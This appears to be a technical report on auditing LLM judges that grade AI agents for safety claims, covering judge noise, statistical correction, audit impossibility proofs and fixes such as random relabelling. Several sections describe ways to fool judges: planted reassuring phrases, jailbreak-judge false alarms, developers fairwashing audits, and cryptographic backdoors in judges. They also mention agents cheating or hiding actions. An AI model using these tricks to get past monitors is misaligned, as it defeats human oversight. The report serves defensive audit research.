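Epstein recommends using fixed rules to score everything a program can check and leaving the rest to the judge, so that the judge's share of the score can be calculated. If the judge controls 15% of a weighted-sum score, changing the judge cannot move the score by more than 15%. In a blend like KnowU-Bench's, the judge's share is 1 − λ. Epstein adds that even a small share can decide whether a system passes a threshold.

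The invented claim has no such ceiling, because a single failed criterion makes a transcript a violation. The rate could range from 1.8%, if the judge passed everything, to 100%, if it failed everything. It is more informative for an auditor that 23 of the 41 violations (56%) depend on the judge alone.

### What temperature does and doesn't explain

A developer can reduce some of this noise by lowering the judge's temperature. In a small test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 0.07 at a temperature of zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The judge ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88 between its average scores and the known order.

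Two studies of judges that grade agents also suggest that average results are stable. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges' alignment scores varied by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had judges check agents' work against rubrics and found that repeat calls made little difference compared with the gaps between judges, although it advises caution about close ranks. These results are reassuring for ranking several agents, but they help less with a claim like "under 5%", where a few verdicts can decide whether the claim holds. If a rerun changed 1% of the judge's verdicts on the 1,000 transcripts and every change added a violation, the developer's count would rise from 41 to 51, or 5.1%.

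Setting the temperature to zero removes only the deliberate randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists other possible sources, including how a server groups requests and small rounding differences in its arithmetic. The setting is also not always available. *AgentJudgeBench* could not use it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open models can be steadier than hosted ones. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Gemma 4 26B at temperature zero changed none of its scores on new requests, while the three hosted judges changed a few, perhaps partly because the format of their requests had changed.

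To separate noise from model updates, an auditor could copy the design of *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which requests each verdict ten times from one pinned model version at temperature zero. If the verdicts still differ, the cause can't be an announced update or sampling.

### Stable verdicts, unstable reasons

Even a judge that repeats its verdict may give a different reason each time. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested four judges on 320 AI-written texts for two human-resources tasks, a performance review and a career statement. Each judge answered yes-or-no questions about every text in 90 runs at temperature zero. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

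Shergadwala compared the judges' reasons by extracting the main evidence from each explanation, such as a number or a quotation, and grouping the explanations whose evidence matched. The stability score is the share of runs in the largest group. The score was 19% when the question was whether a review stayed within 200 words. The judges nearly always repeated their verdict but reported different word counts. The score was above 90% when the evidence was a specific item in the text, such as a named skill or project.

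The low scores on style are less worrying than they look. The score for whether a career statement felt "action-oriented" was 35%, partly because judges cited different words between runs, several of which may have supported the verdict equally well. A changing word count is a clearer failure, because a text has only one length. Even then, the verdict may be right, since 185 and 192 words are both under 200. Shergadwala did not measure how often the verdicts were correct.

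A judge's saved explanation may not be the reason for its verdict. If the judge writes that the agent in transcript 417 "had permission to use the password", the auditor should look for that permission in the log. A program can do part of this check by requiring the judge to quote the log exactly and confirming that the quotation appears there.

On one question in the study, the judges agreed with themselves 99.8% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.52. Kappa can drop like this when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as they would be for an agent that rarely breaks its permissions. An auditor therefore needs to know how many times each verdict was given, along with any agreement figure.

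### Judges against human readers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with people on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from an existing test set and used five attack methods on four open-weight models. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

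An automatic judge called StrongREJECT first screened the answers, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. They agreed with it on 1,437 answers, or 22%. The researchers then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful and half harmless. One judge was right 51% of the time and another 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures do not show that safety judges in general are no better than chance, because the screening removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left a set with a high share of answers that one judge had already misclassified. All four judges were also specialized safety models, older and smaller than the general models that many developers now use. The study does show that a second judge of this kind can't be trusted to separate the first judge's real findings from its false alarms. It provides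 little evidence about the first judge's misses, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed.

A judge's false alarms can badly distort a comparison of attacks. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as a success if the judge flags any answer. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false flags in 10,000 tries. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that people confirmed).

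Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, well below guessing. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes the test more reliable but removes the harms that are hardest to recognize, and a developer who made the same selection would have to disclose it.

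### What sways a judge

Some errors depend on how an answer is written. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), found that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. It also cites *Know Thy Judge* (2025), by Eiras and colleagues, among studies in which small style changes substantially raised miss rates. An agent that explains itself politely might therefore get a better verdict than a blunt one that did the same thing.

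Planted phrases can have a larger effect. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests judges on accuracy, robustness to rewording, resistance to gaming, and whether their stated confidence matches how often they are right. The judges read 168 invented scenarios about cryptoasset advertisements and decide whether each advertisement meets one of two British regulatory principles. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires good outcomes for customers.

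On ordinary Consumer Duty cases, a judge built on the open model gpt-oss-120b was right 74% of the time. Sarkar then inserted reassuring statements such as "Client can absorb a total loss" into advertisements that still broke the rule, and accuracy fell to 27%. On the other principle, where the inserted phrases were vaguer, accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%. The judge seems to have accepted specific assertions as facts. A judge could make the same mistake when an agent writes "the user has already approved this" in its log.

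The size of the drop is uncertain. The manipulated set had 28 cases across both principles, so each figure is based on only about 14, and Sarkar alone set the correct answers. The same model also wrote the scenarios. A second judge from another model family often disagreed with the first on the manipulated Consumer Duty cases. Sarkar takes this as evidence that the weakness comes from the model, not the scenarios, but disagreement between two judges doesn't show which was right.

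Sarkar also tried a hybrid in which a keyword counter decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to the judge. The hybrid's accuracy was zero on the manipulated advertisements for the first principle. Because of the planted words, the keyword counter classed these cases as clear and passed none of them to the judge, which would have got most of them right. A developer who uses simple rules to decide which transcripts the judge reads could have the same problem.

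A judge may also apply its own standard of safety instead of the rubric's. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on human-labelled material in five languages. They added worked examples to the prompt, either with correct labels or with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsafe prompts caught, was 0.68 without examples, 0.71 with correct ones and 0.69 with swapped ones. On another dataset, the swapped examples lowered performance more, but mainly for a few of the weaker judges.

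Bad examples seldom mislead a judge, which is reassuring, but the same result means that good examples do little to teach it a developer's policy. Judges did use new information when they did not already lean strongly toward one verdict. On 194 English prompts that relied on slang or events from after July 2025, a short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06. When the prompt's definition of safety conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, Alloula and colleagues found that they mostly followed their training.

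Most of these tests used single requests, but the concern also applies to agent transcripts. Whether an agent "opened more private data than the task needed" depends on the developer's policy about what the task needs. If the judge applies its own standard instead, its errors will be concentrated where the policy is unusual. An auditor could check for this by changing the policy in the prompt and seeing whether the verdicts change to match.

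### A judge that found most of the cheating

A more tightly controlled judge performed better. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads the logs of AI agents doing research and looks for cheating, among other things. Auditors of another benchmark had already ruled on whether the agent had trained on test items or used a forbidden model in 90 of the runs. Without seeing those rulings, the system flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had found to be cheating, and its verdicts held when it scored the runs again. The log of the eleventh run did not include the script that would have exposed the cheating.

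The design gives the judge little freedom. The judge (GLM-5.3 for these runs) picks out actions and claims and must quote the log for each one, and a program discards any item whose quotation isn't in the log. To find cheating, the judge answers a narrow question three times about whether an action breaks a quoted rule, and the majority answer is used. The program does the counting. This design resembles Epstein's Semi-Rigid method more than the Free one, and it suggests that narrow questions help, although nobody has compared the two approaches on the same logs. It also requires many calls to the judge, with a median of 652 per run.

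The system caught 10 of the 11 cheating runs, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the share caught is about 59% to nearly 100%. Eight of the 11 came from a single task, so the result may not hold for other kinds of cheating. The system flagged 23 runs in all, including 12 or 13 that the auditors had reviewed and not ruled to be cheating. Some of those flags may be correct, since Shi and colleagues also count conduct outside the auditors' two categories, such as rerunning an experiment with different random seeds and keeping the best result. If all of them were false alarms, the system would have wrongly flagged about one honest run in six.

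### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Once people have labelled enough records, an auditor can use the judge's error rates to adjust its score. Two terms are standard here. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of acceptable records that it passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The judge's flags consist of the real violations it catches and the acceptable records it flags by mistake:

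observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge scores all 1,000 transcripts by itself and flags 5% of them. If its sensitivity is 0.55 and its specificity is 0.99, the estimated violation rate is 0.04 / 0.54, or about 7.4%, so the developer could not claim a rate under 5%. With the same judge, the developer's reported 4.1% would become 5.7%, which is also above the limit.

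However, that calculation treats the whole pipeline as one judge. In the invented claim, rules caught 18 of the 41 violations. If the rules are right, only the other 982 transcripts need correcting. The judge flagged 23 of those, or 2.3%, which the formula corrects to about 24 violations. Adding the 18 gives 42, or 4.2% of all transcripts, so the claim still holds.

The result is so different because of false alarms. At a specificity of 0.99, the judge would raise about ten false alarms among 982 transcripts, which is nearly half of its 23 flags. If there were no false alarms, the same sensitivity would imply about 42 violations that only the judge could catch, for a total of 60, or 6.0%. The claim therefore depends on whether the judge's false-alarm rate is zero or 1%. To measure a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, an auditor would need around 1,500 labelled clean transcripts,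 which is more than are available for this claim.

Having people read the 23 flagged transcripts takes much less work. They can count the false alarms directly, so only the misses need estimating. With a sensitivity of 0.55, the total passes 50 if the readers confirm 18 or more of the 23.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because real violations are rare. An auditor might collect 20 known violations and find that the judge catches 11, which gives a sensitivity of 0.55 with a 95% interval from about 32% to 77%. If all 23 flags were real, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 4.8% to about 9%, so the auditor could not tell whether the claim is true.

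The correction becomes unusable when a judge is close to guessing, because the judge's verdicts then contain little information about which items are harmful. On a set that is half harmful and half harmless, sensitivity plus specificity equals twice the accuracy. For a judge that is right 51% of the time, like the weakest figure above from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the correction's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) would be only 0.02. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would then become an error of 50 points in the corrected rate.

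### Error rates that don't travel

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the developer's transcripts as on the labelled ones. Suppose an auditor measures the judge's sensitivity as 0.90 on transcripts from an older agent whose violations were blatant. The correction then lowers an observed violation rate of 5% to 4.5%, and a claim of "under 5%" passes. If the new agent's violations are subtler and the judge catches only 55% of them, the true rate is 7.4%.

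In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly judged about 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests, and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The requests and the judge were the same, so the difference came from how the two models write. The type of attack also affected accuracy, but the direction of the effect varied between models. Sarkar's planted phrases changed a judge's accuracy by 47 points while the model, task and rubric stayed the same.

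Judges may be less accurate on outputs that were optimized against a judge. One of the five jailbreak attacks used a judge's score as feedback while it searched for a better prompt. On that attack's results against Llama-3.1-8B, a different judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of 0.48. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.48 is slightly worse than guessing. On a related attack that did not use a judge's feedback, JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64. This is one judge on one model, but the mechanism is plausible, because a search that rewards high scores from a judge will find the judge's mistakes as well as real successes. A developer that trains its agent with the same judge it later uses for the safety claim creates a similar pressure towards violations that the judge passes.

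The labelled records used to measure a judge's error rates should come from the same agent and the same kinds of task as the claim, and be scored by the same version of the judge. Error rates should be measured separately for each criterion, since a judge that rarely misses an instruction planted in a document may often miss an agent hiding what it did. An auditor can write violations to estimate these rates, but they are likely to be more obvious than the agent's own.

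### When the readers disagree

People also make mistakes, but the formula treats their labels as correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain real violations, and human readers mislabel 5% of the violations and 5% of the clean transcripts. They will mark about 48 of the 50 real violations and about 48 of the 950 clean transcripts, for a total of about 95. A very good judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, would then appear to miss more than half of the violations. If the auditor puts these apparent error rates into the formula, the estimated violation rate will be 9.5%, almost twice the real rate of 5%.

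The 9.5% is exactly the rate the readers reported. The correction can only convert the judge's score into the one the readers would have given, however good the judge is. Labels that are right 95% of the time are good enough when half of the records are violations, but not when one in 20 is. A second independent reading of every transcript that a reader marks as a violation would remove many of the false positives with little extra work.

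Some disagreements reflect different standards rather than mistakes. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* recorded whether a model tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Readers who counted only workable instructions would have found less harm, and the judges' error rates would have been different. Careful readers could also disagree about Transcript 417, in which the agent found the password in a file in its own folder. Someone might argue that the developer had left it there for the agent to use.

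If two readers disagree over cases like this, an auditor can run the correction once with each reader's labels and report both results, because averaging the labels would hide the disagreement. If the claim passes with one set and fails with the other, the developer has to define the criterion more precisely before anyone can say whether the judge applies it correctly.

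## What can be proved from a judge's answers alone

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may ask an auditor to accept the judge's agreement with the rules instead. The earlier example of four invented rules illustrates why this agreement is weak evidence. A short proof shows that this holds in general and helps identify what the auditor would have to add.

### Two judges with the same agreement score

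Let D be the set of doubly scored items and U the set of judge-only items. For any item x, J(x) is the judge's verdict and R(x) is the rule's verdict. The agreement score is the share of items in D for which J(x) = R(x). Now define another judge, J′:

J′(x) = J(x) if x is in D

J′(x) = "pass" if x is in U

J′ gives the same verdicts as J on D, the items that count towards the agreement score, so the two judges have the same score, but J′ misses every violation in U. Another judge could match J on D and be wrong about every item in U. The error rate on U can therefore be anything from 0 to 100% for any agreement score, even 100%. This is true for a D of any size, so collecting more doubly scored items does not help.

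An auditor with the saved verdicts would notice if a judge had passed all 6,000 judge-only items, but couldn't determine the judge's error rate without the correct answers. The auditor's records would be the same whether every verdict on those items was right or every verdict was wrong, so any method of estimating the error rate from those records would give the same figure in both cases. The true rates are 0 and 100%, so the estimate would be off by at least 50 percentage points in one case.

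*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) applies the same argument to calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The argument holds for any language-model judge, however capable, if nobody supplies correct labels. Wang concludes that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration, but this is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof concerns the worst case. Few auditors would take seriously the possibility that every verdict is wrong. However, they would dismiss it because of what they believe about the judge, not because of its agreement score.

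The argument still applies when a reference judge is added, because its verdicts aren't known to be correct either. In *Not Self-Decidable*, for example, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can tell which conditions in a set of rules a fixed program could check. Rhodes first tried to confirm the models' choices by measuring agreement with a reference judge. Agreement rose from 30% to 77% across bands of cases, but the share of conditions that a program could check stayed the same. Rhodes attributes this to the reference judge sharing the models' blind spot. The study's answer key for real rules also came from a language model, so it is open to a similar objection.

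### Assumptions that would connect the two groups

An auditor can learn about U from D only by assuming something about how they are related. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this for classifiers. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data can be estimated only if the assumptions about how the new data differ are strong enough to determine how the correct answers depend on the inputs.

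The simplest such assumption is that the items in D and U are alike, as if someone had picked 4,000 of the 10,000 items at random and written rules for them. The judge's error rate on D would then be a fair estimate of its error rate on U. Statistical methods that combine a few human labels with many model predictions often start from this assumption, including those in *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) and *Task-Agnostic Machine-Learning-Assisted Inference* (2024).

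A hybrid pipeline violates the assumption by design, because U holds the criteria that nobody turned into a program. *Predictions as Surrogates* handles milder differences by giving more weight to items that are rarer in one group than in the other. Reweighting can't work here because D has no examples of the criterion "hid any of this from the user" to weight.

*Task-Agnostic Machine-Learning-Assisted Inference* offers a test for whether the two sets differ, based on comparing the same estimate from each. For the invented claim, such a test on the judge's flag rates could be falsely reassuring. If the judge agrees with the rules and each flagged transcript has one flagged item, it flags 18 of 4,000 items in D (0.45%) and 23 of 6,000 in U (0.38%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, but the judge could still have caught every violation in U or only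 half of them.

Some evidence also suggests that judges behave differently on different types of criteria. Shergadwala found that judges were slightly less consistent on criteria with a checkable answer than on subjective ones, contrary to what one might expect. On one requirement with several parts, agreement among the small judges' verdicts fell to 88.6%. These figures measure only repeatability, but they suggest that a judge's performance on one type of criterion may not predict its performance on another.

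An auditor might instead assume that the judge can't tell which items the rules cover, and so can't be deliberately accurate on D and careless on U. But the prompt normally contains the criterion, which may let the judge tell. In clear cases, the four models that Rhodes tested agreed almost perfectly on which criteria a program could check, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On regulatory text, the kappas were only 0.20 to 0.50, so a judge might find some real criteria hard to sort. Even then, the assumption rules out only targeted errors, because the judge could still do worse on U if the criteria there are harder.

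### The score with no trust in the judge

An auditor who makes no assumptions about the judge can still put limits on a weighted score. Suppose the rules carry a share w of the score and have a pass rate p, while the judge carries the rest and the true pass rate on its items is q. The total is

total = w · p + (1 − w) · q

If the rules account for 40% of the score and 92% of their items pass, they contribute 0.40 × 92, or 36.8 points out of 100. The judge's part contributes between 0 and 60 points, so the true total lies between 36.8 and 96.8 points.

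This interval holds as long as the rules are right. It would refute a claim of 97% and confirm a claim of at least 35%, but a developer is more likely to claim around 90%, which it could neither confirm nor refute. The interval's width always equals the judge's weight, so narrowing it to five points would mean giving the rules 95% of the weight. If up to 2% of the rules' verdicts were wrong, the interval would widen by 0.8 points at each end.

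### When the developer controls the answers

Several theorems cover auditors who can only query a model, but the theorems are about the fairness of classifiers, such as programs that screen loan or job applications. The auditor wants to know whether the classifier treats two groups equally, and the company may show the auditor a fairer model than the one it uses.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that if a company knows the auditor's queries and fairness measure, an auditor who sees only the company's answers cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. If the company's real model passes, it sends the real answers. If the model fails, the company looks for a set of answers that would pass and sends those instead. If such a set exists, an honest company with a fair model could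 have sent the same answers. If none exists, every company would fail, so the audit would be useless.

The proof also applies if the auditor measures agreement with known rules. A developer can apply the rules to the auditor's items and return the results as the judge's verdicts. Perfect agreement would then show only that someone had applied the rules.

The remedy in the same paper is to compare the company's answers with a source the company doesn't control, such as the website its ordinary users see. In a simulated audit of an income classifier, the company made its model look fair by changing 32% of its negative answers about women. The auditor matched 127 answers against the second source and detected the manipulation 70% of the time, even though the matching was only 94.2% accurate.

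This remedy is harder to apply to a judge, which usually has no ordinary users. If the judge is a commercial model, the auditor can put the same items to the vendor, but must allow for verdicts that change from run to run. The auditor should measure that variation independently, because a developer could hide manipulation by overstating it. A second proof in the paper shows that a company can hide its manipulation in a similar way, by overstating how often honest answers would differ between the sources.

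Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, give the company less freedom. It must stand by every answer it has given, and the auditor knows what family of models it uses. After the audit, the company may switch to any model in that family that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The measure is demographic parity, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, which can range from −1 to 1. If the family is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the largest gap in parity between two models that fit the audit is

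2 − (a + b)

where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. To prove this, take one model that accepts everyone in the first group and rejects everyone in the second, except where the audit has fixed the answer, and another that does the reverse. Both are consistent with the audit. An auditor who has queried 10% of each group is left with a possible gap of 1.8 out of a maximum of 2.

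The formula depends on how many people the auditor asked about but not on which ones, so no choice of queries beats random sampling with the same proportions. Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can fit any answers on the audited items while staying accurate elsewhere. In experiments with four types of model on three datasets, more flexible models left more room for manipulation, although the effect was weaker on one dataset.

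This is the agreement argument in another form. A language model is very flexible, and a developer could always put a lookup table of approved answers in front of it. If the auditor knows the correctness of 4,000 verdicts out of 10,000, the overall error rate can still vary by 60 percentage points, the same width as the score interval. However, the problem of a switch after the audit doesn't apply here, because a safety claim depends on verdicts the judge has already given, and replacing the judge doesn't alter the auditor's copy of them.

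An auditor may also know some of the right answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that this does not help if the company knows what the auditor expects, because the company can then choose answers that are both fair and expected, as long as such answers exist. Published rules have the same weakness, since the company can read them.

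Private labels can help an auditor detect manipulation. In one analysis, the auditor accuses the company of manipulation if its answers differ from the private labels by more than a tolerance τ. Let δ be the distance from those labels to the nearest set of fair answers. A company with an unfair model changes as few answers as it can to look fair, which may take it outside the tolerance. Detection is impossible if δ is zero and certain if δ equals τ. Between those values, the chance of detection depends on the ratio δ/τ and the number of queries. The proof assumes that an honest model is always within the tolerance and that all models within it are equally likely. In the experiments, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. In three of four setups, they could still hide some unfairness when the auditor had 5,000 labelled items.

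The advice to keep labels private applies equally to judges. In one respect labels are more useful for auditing a judge, because the auditor can use them to measure its errors directly, whereas in a fairness audit they are only a clue to manipulation. The formula for the chance of detection doesn't apply to judges, because it assumes that honest answers are close to the labels, and the auditor is still trying to find out whether the judge's answers are close to the correct ones. The labels also have to cover judge-only criteria, or checking answers against them will repeat the agreement test.

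*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that a developer may need to change only a few answers, so a few private labels may not be enough. Suppose a developer passes nine violating transcripts out of 1,000, and the auditor has private labels for 50 chosen at random. The chance that the 50 include any of the nine is about 37%. The paper proposes a protocol that prevents the developer from tailoring its changes to the audit set.

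### Errors behind a secret key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even access to the judge's weights may not solve the problem. Anyone with the secret key to one of their backdoors can get whatever output they want by making a small change to any input, while the model behaves normally for everyone else. A developer with the key to a backdoored judge might get a transcript passed by altering the last digits of some timestamps.

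One backdoor construction works on any classifier. The builder adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature. If secure signatures are possible, as cryptographers generally assume, nobody else can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This holds even for someone who has the weights, although they might notice the added component, which the construction does not hide.

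Another construction conceals the backdoor completely, but only in simple networks with a single hidden layer. It uses a training method that sets the first layer at random and trains only the output layer. The builder uses the required data and otherwise follows the method, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. An auditor with the weights and the training data therefore can't distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it does not show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

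Whether an auditor can reconstruct a backdoor also depends on how the builder installed it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The training procedure has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples from the same source could learn this by running the same procedure, so a trigger too hard for the auditor to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

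This result doesn't apply to the construction that tampers with random numbers, because that construction doesn't work through the labels. Kaneko also assumes that the auditor already has examples of triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. Still, a developer who tunes a judge only by training it on labelled transcripts is in a similar position to Kaneko's attacker, so cryptography probably would not hide the pattern in that judge's errors from an auditor who had collected enough of them.

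A tuned judge can give wrong verdicts without a backdoor, since its errors occur on ordinary items that only the judge grades. The triggers for an undetectable backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or the model's accuracy would reveal a problem. An auditor who tests a backdoored judge on new transcripts will therefore probably find nothing. But if the developer has put the trigger into its own agent's transcripts, the developer's results will contain the wrong verdicts, and a person can find them by reading those transcripts.

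### Relabelling after the verdicts are fixed

An auditor can still check verdicts that already exist, despite these theorems. The developer first hands over all 6,000 judge-only verdicts, or publishes a hash of the file as a commitment. The auditor then picks k items at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer learns which items the auditor picked only after it is too late to correct the verdicts on them.

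If a share e of the verdicts is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^k

If 3% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, an auditor who relabels 100 randomly chosen verdicts has a 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one error. If the auditor relabels k verdicts and finds no errors, the error rate e is below about 3/k with 95% confidence, a limit found by solving (1 − e)^k = 0.05. Finding no errors in 100 relabels puts the rate below about 3%, and finding none in 300 puts it below about 1%. If the auditor finds three errors in 100, the 95% upper limit is about 7.6%.

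The calculation is valid for any judge, even one that has been tuned or backdoored or that answers at random. It requires correct labels and a random sample from the complete list of verdicts, and it covers only the transcripts the developer saved.

Checking 100 relabels can greatly narrow the possible range of a weighted score. Suppose the judge in the earlier example reported a 95% pass rate on the part it graded, for a total of 93.8%. If the auditor finds no errors in 100 relabels, the true pass rate on that part is between about 92% and 98%, and the total is between 92.0% and 95.6%. The interval for the total shrinks from 60 points to less than four.

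Checking the invented claim takes many more relabels because violations are rare. If 50 of the 6,000 judge-only items were violations, a judge that passed everything would have an error rate of 0.83%, and 100 relabels would have a 43% chance of finding no errors. Nine missed violations in different transcripts would make the claim false, and the auditor would have to relabel about 1,700 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is about as much work as reading the 270 transcripts calculated earlier. Wang finds a similar limit for calibration, where an auditor needs about 1/ε labels to detect a problem if the model's error rate is ε.

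Reading whole transcripts often takes less work than reading scattered items, but the auditor then has to count transcripts, not items. A judge that misreads one transcript may give several wrong verdicts on it, so 17 transcripts with six verdicts each provide less evidence than 102 items chosen separately. Starting with the items on which a reference judge disagrees may find errors sooner, but the 3/k limit applies only to items chosen at random.

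Relabelling can find errors but can't show whether anyone intended them. Suppose an auditor relabels 100 doubly scored items and finds no errors, then relabels 100 judge-only items and finds six. If the two groups had the same underlying error rate, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. A judge tuned to agree with the rules could produce this split, but so could an honestly chosen judge if the judge-only criteria were harder to apply. To distinguish between these explanations, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the judge's results on held-out checks or the developer's records of how it chose the judge.

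## Tests for a judge tuned to agree with the rule-based checks

Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how closely its scores follow the rules' scores and how often it repeats its own verdicts. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results on both. Its benchmark has 600 tasks in which an agent working on a computer gets false or outdated reports from other agents and has to find out what is true and act on it. Code scores 1,147 of the benchmark's checks, and a judge scores the other 2,137. Ranking 15 models separately on each set of checks gives two rankings with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The judge also gave three verdicts on every check, and all three agreed in 97.5% of 19,419 judgments.

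### What the usual figures leave open

A competent judge would produce figures like these, because a good agent tends to do well on both kinds of check and an accurate judge's scores would reflect this, but so would a judge with a serious flaw. Suppose model A fails 20% of the judged checks, model B fails 30%, and the judge misses 40% of each model's failures. The judge will report failure rates of 12% and 18%. These rates rank the models correctly, but a false claim that model A fails less than 15% of the time would pass.

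Shared blind spots have the same effect. If neither the rule-based checks nor the judge detects borrowed passwords, an agent that often borrows them keeps its place in both rankings. Tuning could raise the correlation further, pushing it towards 1 if the judge stopped applying its own criteria and passed whatever agents the checks had passed. Each of these judges could also give the same answer all three times, since three answers from one model to one prompt measure only repeatability.

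A low correlation is just as hard to interpret. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as telephone agents. It uses code to check their tool calls and a judge to score matters such as whether the caller consented. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the code scores and the judged scores for the same tasks is only about 0.29. The model with the best judged score came fifth on the code checks. The judge may be wrong, or making a correct tool call and getting consent may be different skills.

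Lai and colleagues also based several of their main findings on code checks alone, and they acknowledge that no human study has tested the judge. They had two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, regrade the tasks, and the kappas were at least 0.90, which makes it unlikely that the scores reflect one model's quirks. The regrading is weaker evidence against tuning, because a second model given the same criteria and instructions also gets any tuning they contain. *DREAMS* (2025), a system that runs simulations of materials, illustrates how much the instructions can matter. Five Anthropic models performed similarly with the same judging rules, and the paper credits the rules for most of the performance.

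### Tuning with good intentions

Auditors should welcome how Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned the two judges in *SciIF*. The benchmark tests whether models can solve 334 university-level science problems while following instructions such as stating units and assumptions. Fixed rules check what they can, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the rest. An instruction counts as followed only if both judges agree that it was.

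At first, GPT-5.1 gave a pass rate of 68.7% and Gemini gave 88.0%. Su and colleagues examined 50 items and found at least one disagreement on 19 of them. On a biology problem, both judges accepted the calculation but differed over whether the answer had to define the symbols S₁ and S₂ separately, which the rubric didn't specify. After the researchers rewrote the rubric to settle such questions, the pass rates were 79.1% and 81.4%, which narrowed the gap from 19.3 points to 2.3.

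They tuned the prompts on items that never counted towards a reported score, described the changes, and then kept the prompts unchanged for all experiments. This makes the tuning legitimate, but the 2.3-point gap shows only that the judges now apply a similar standard. GPT-5.1 became more lenient and Gemini became stricter, and neither change was necessarily a correction. The paper's procedure for human checks covers whether a model's final answer matches the reference answer, but not whether the model followed the instructions.

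Some developers also openly train judges towards known answers. *CompassJudger-2* (2025), for example, describes a judge trained with a reward for verdicts that match the known label.

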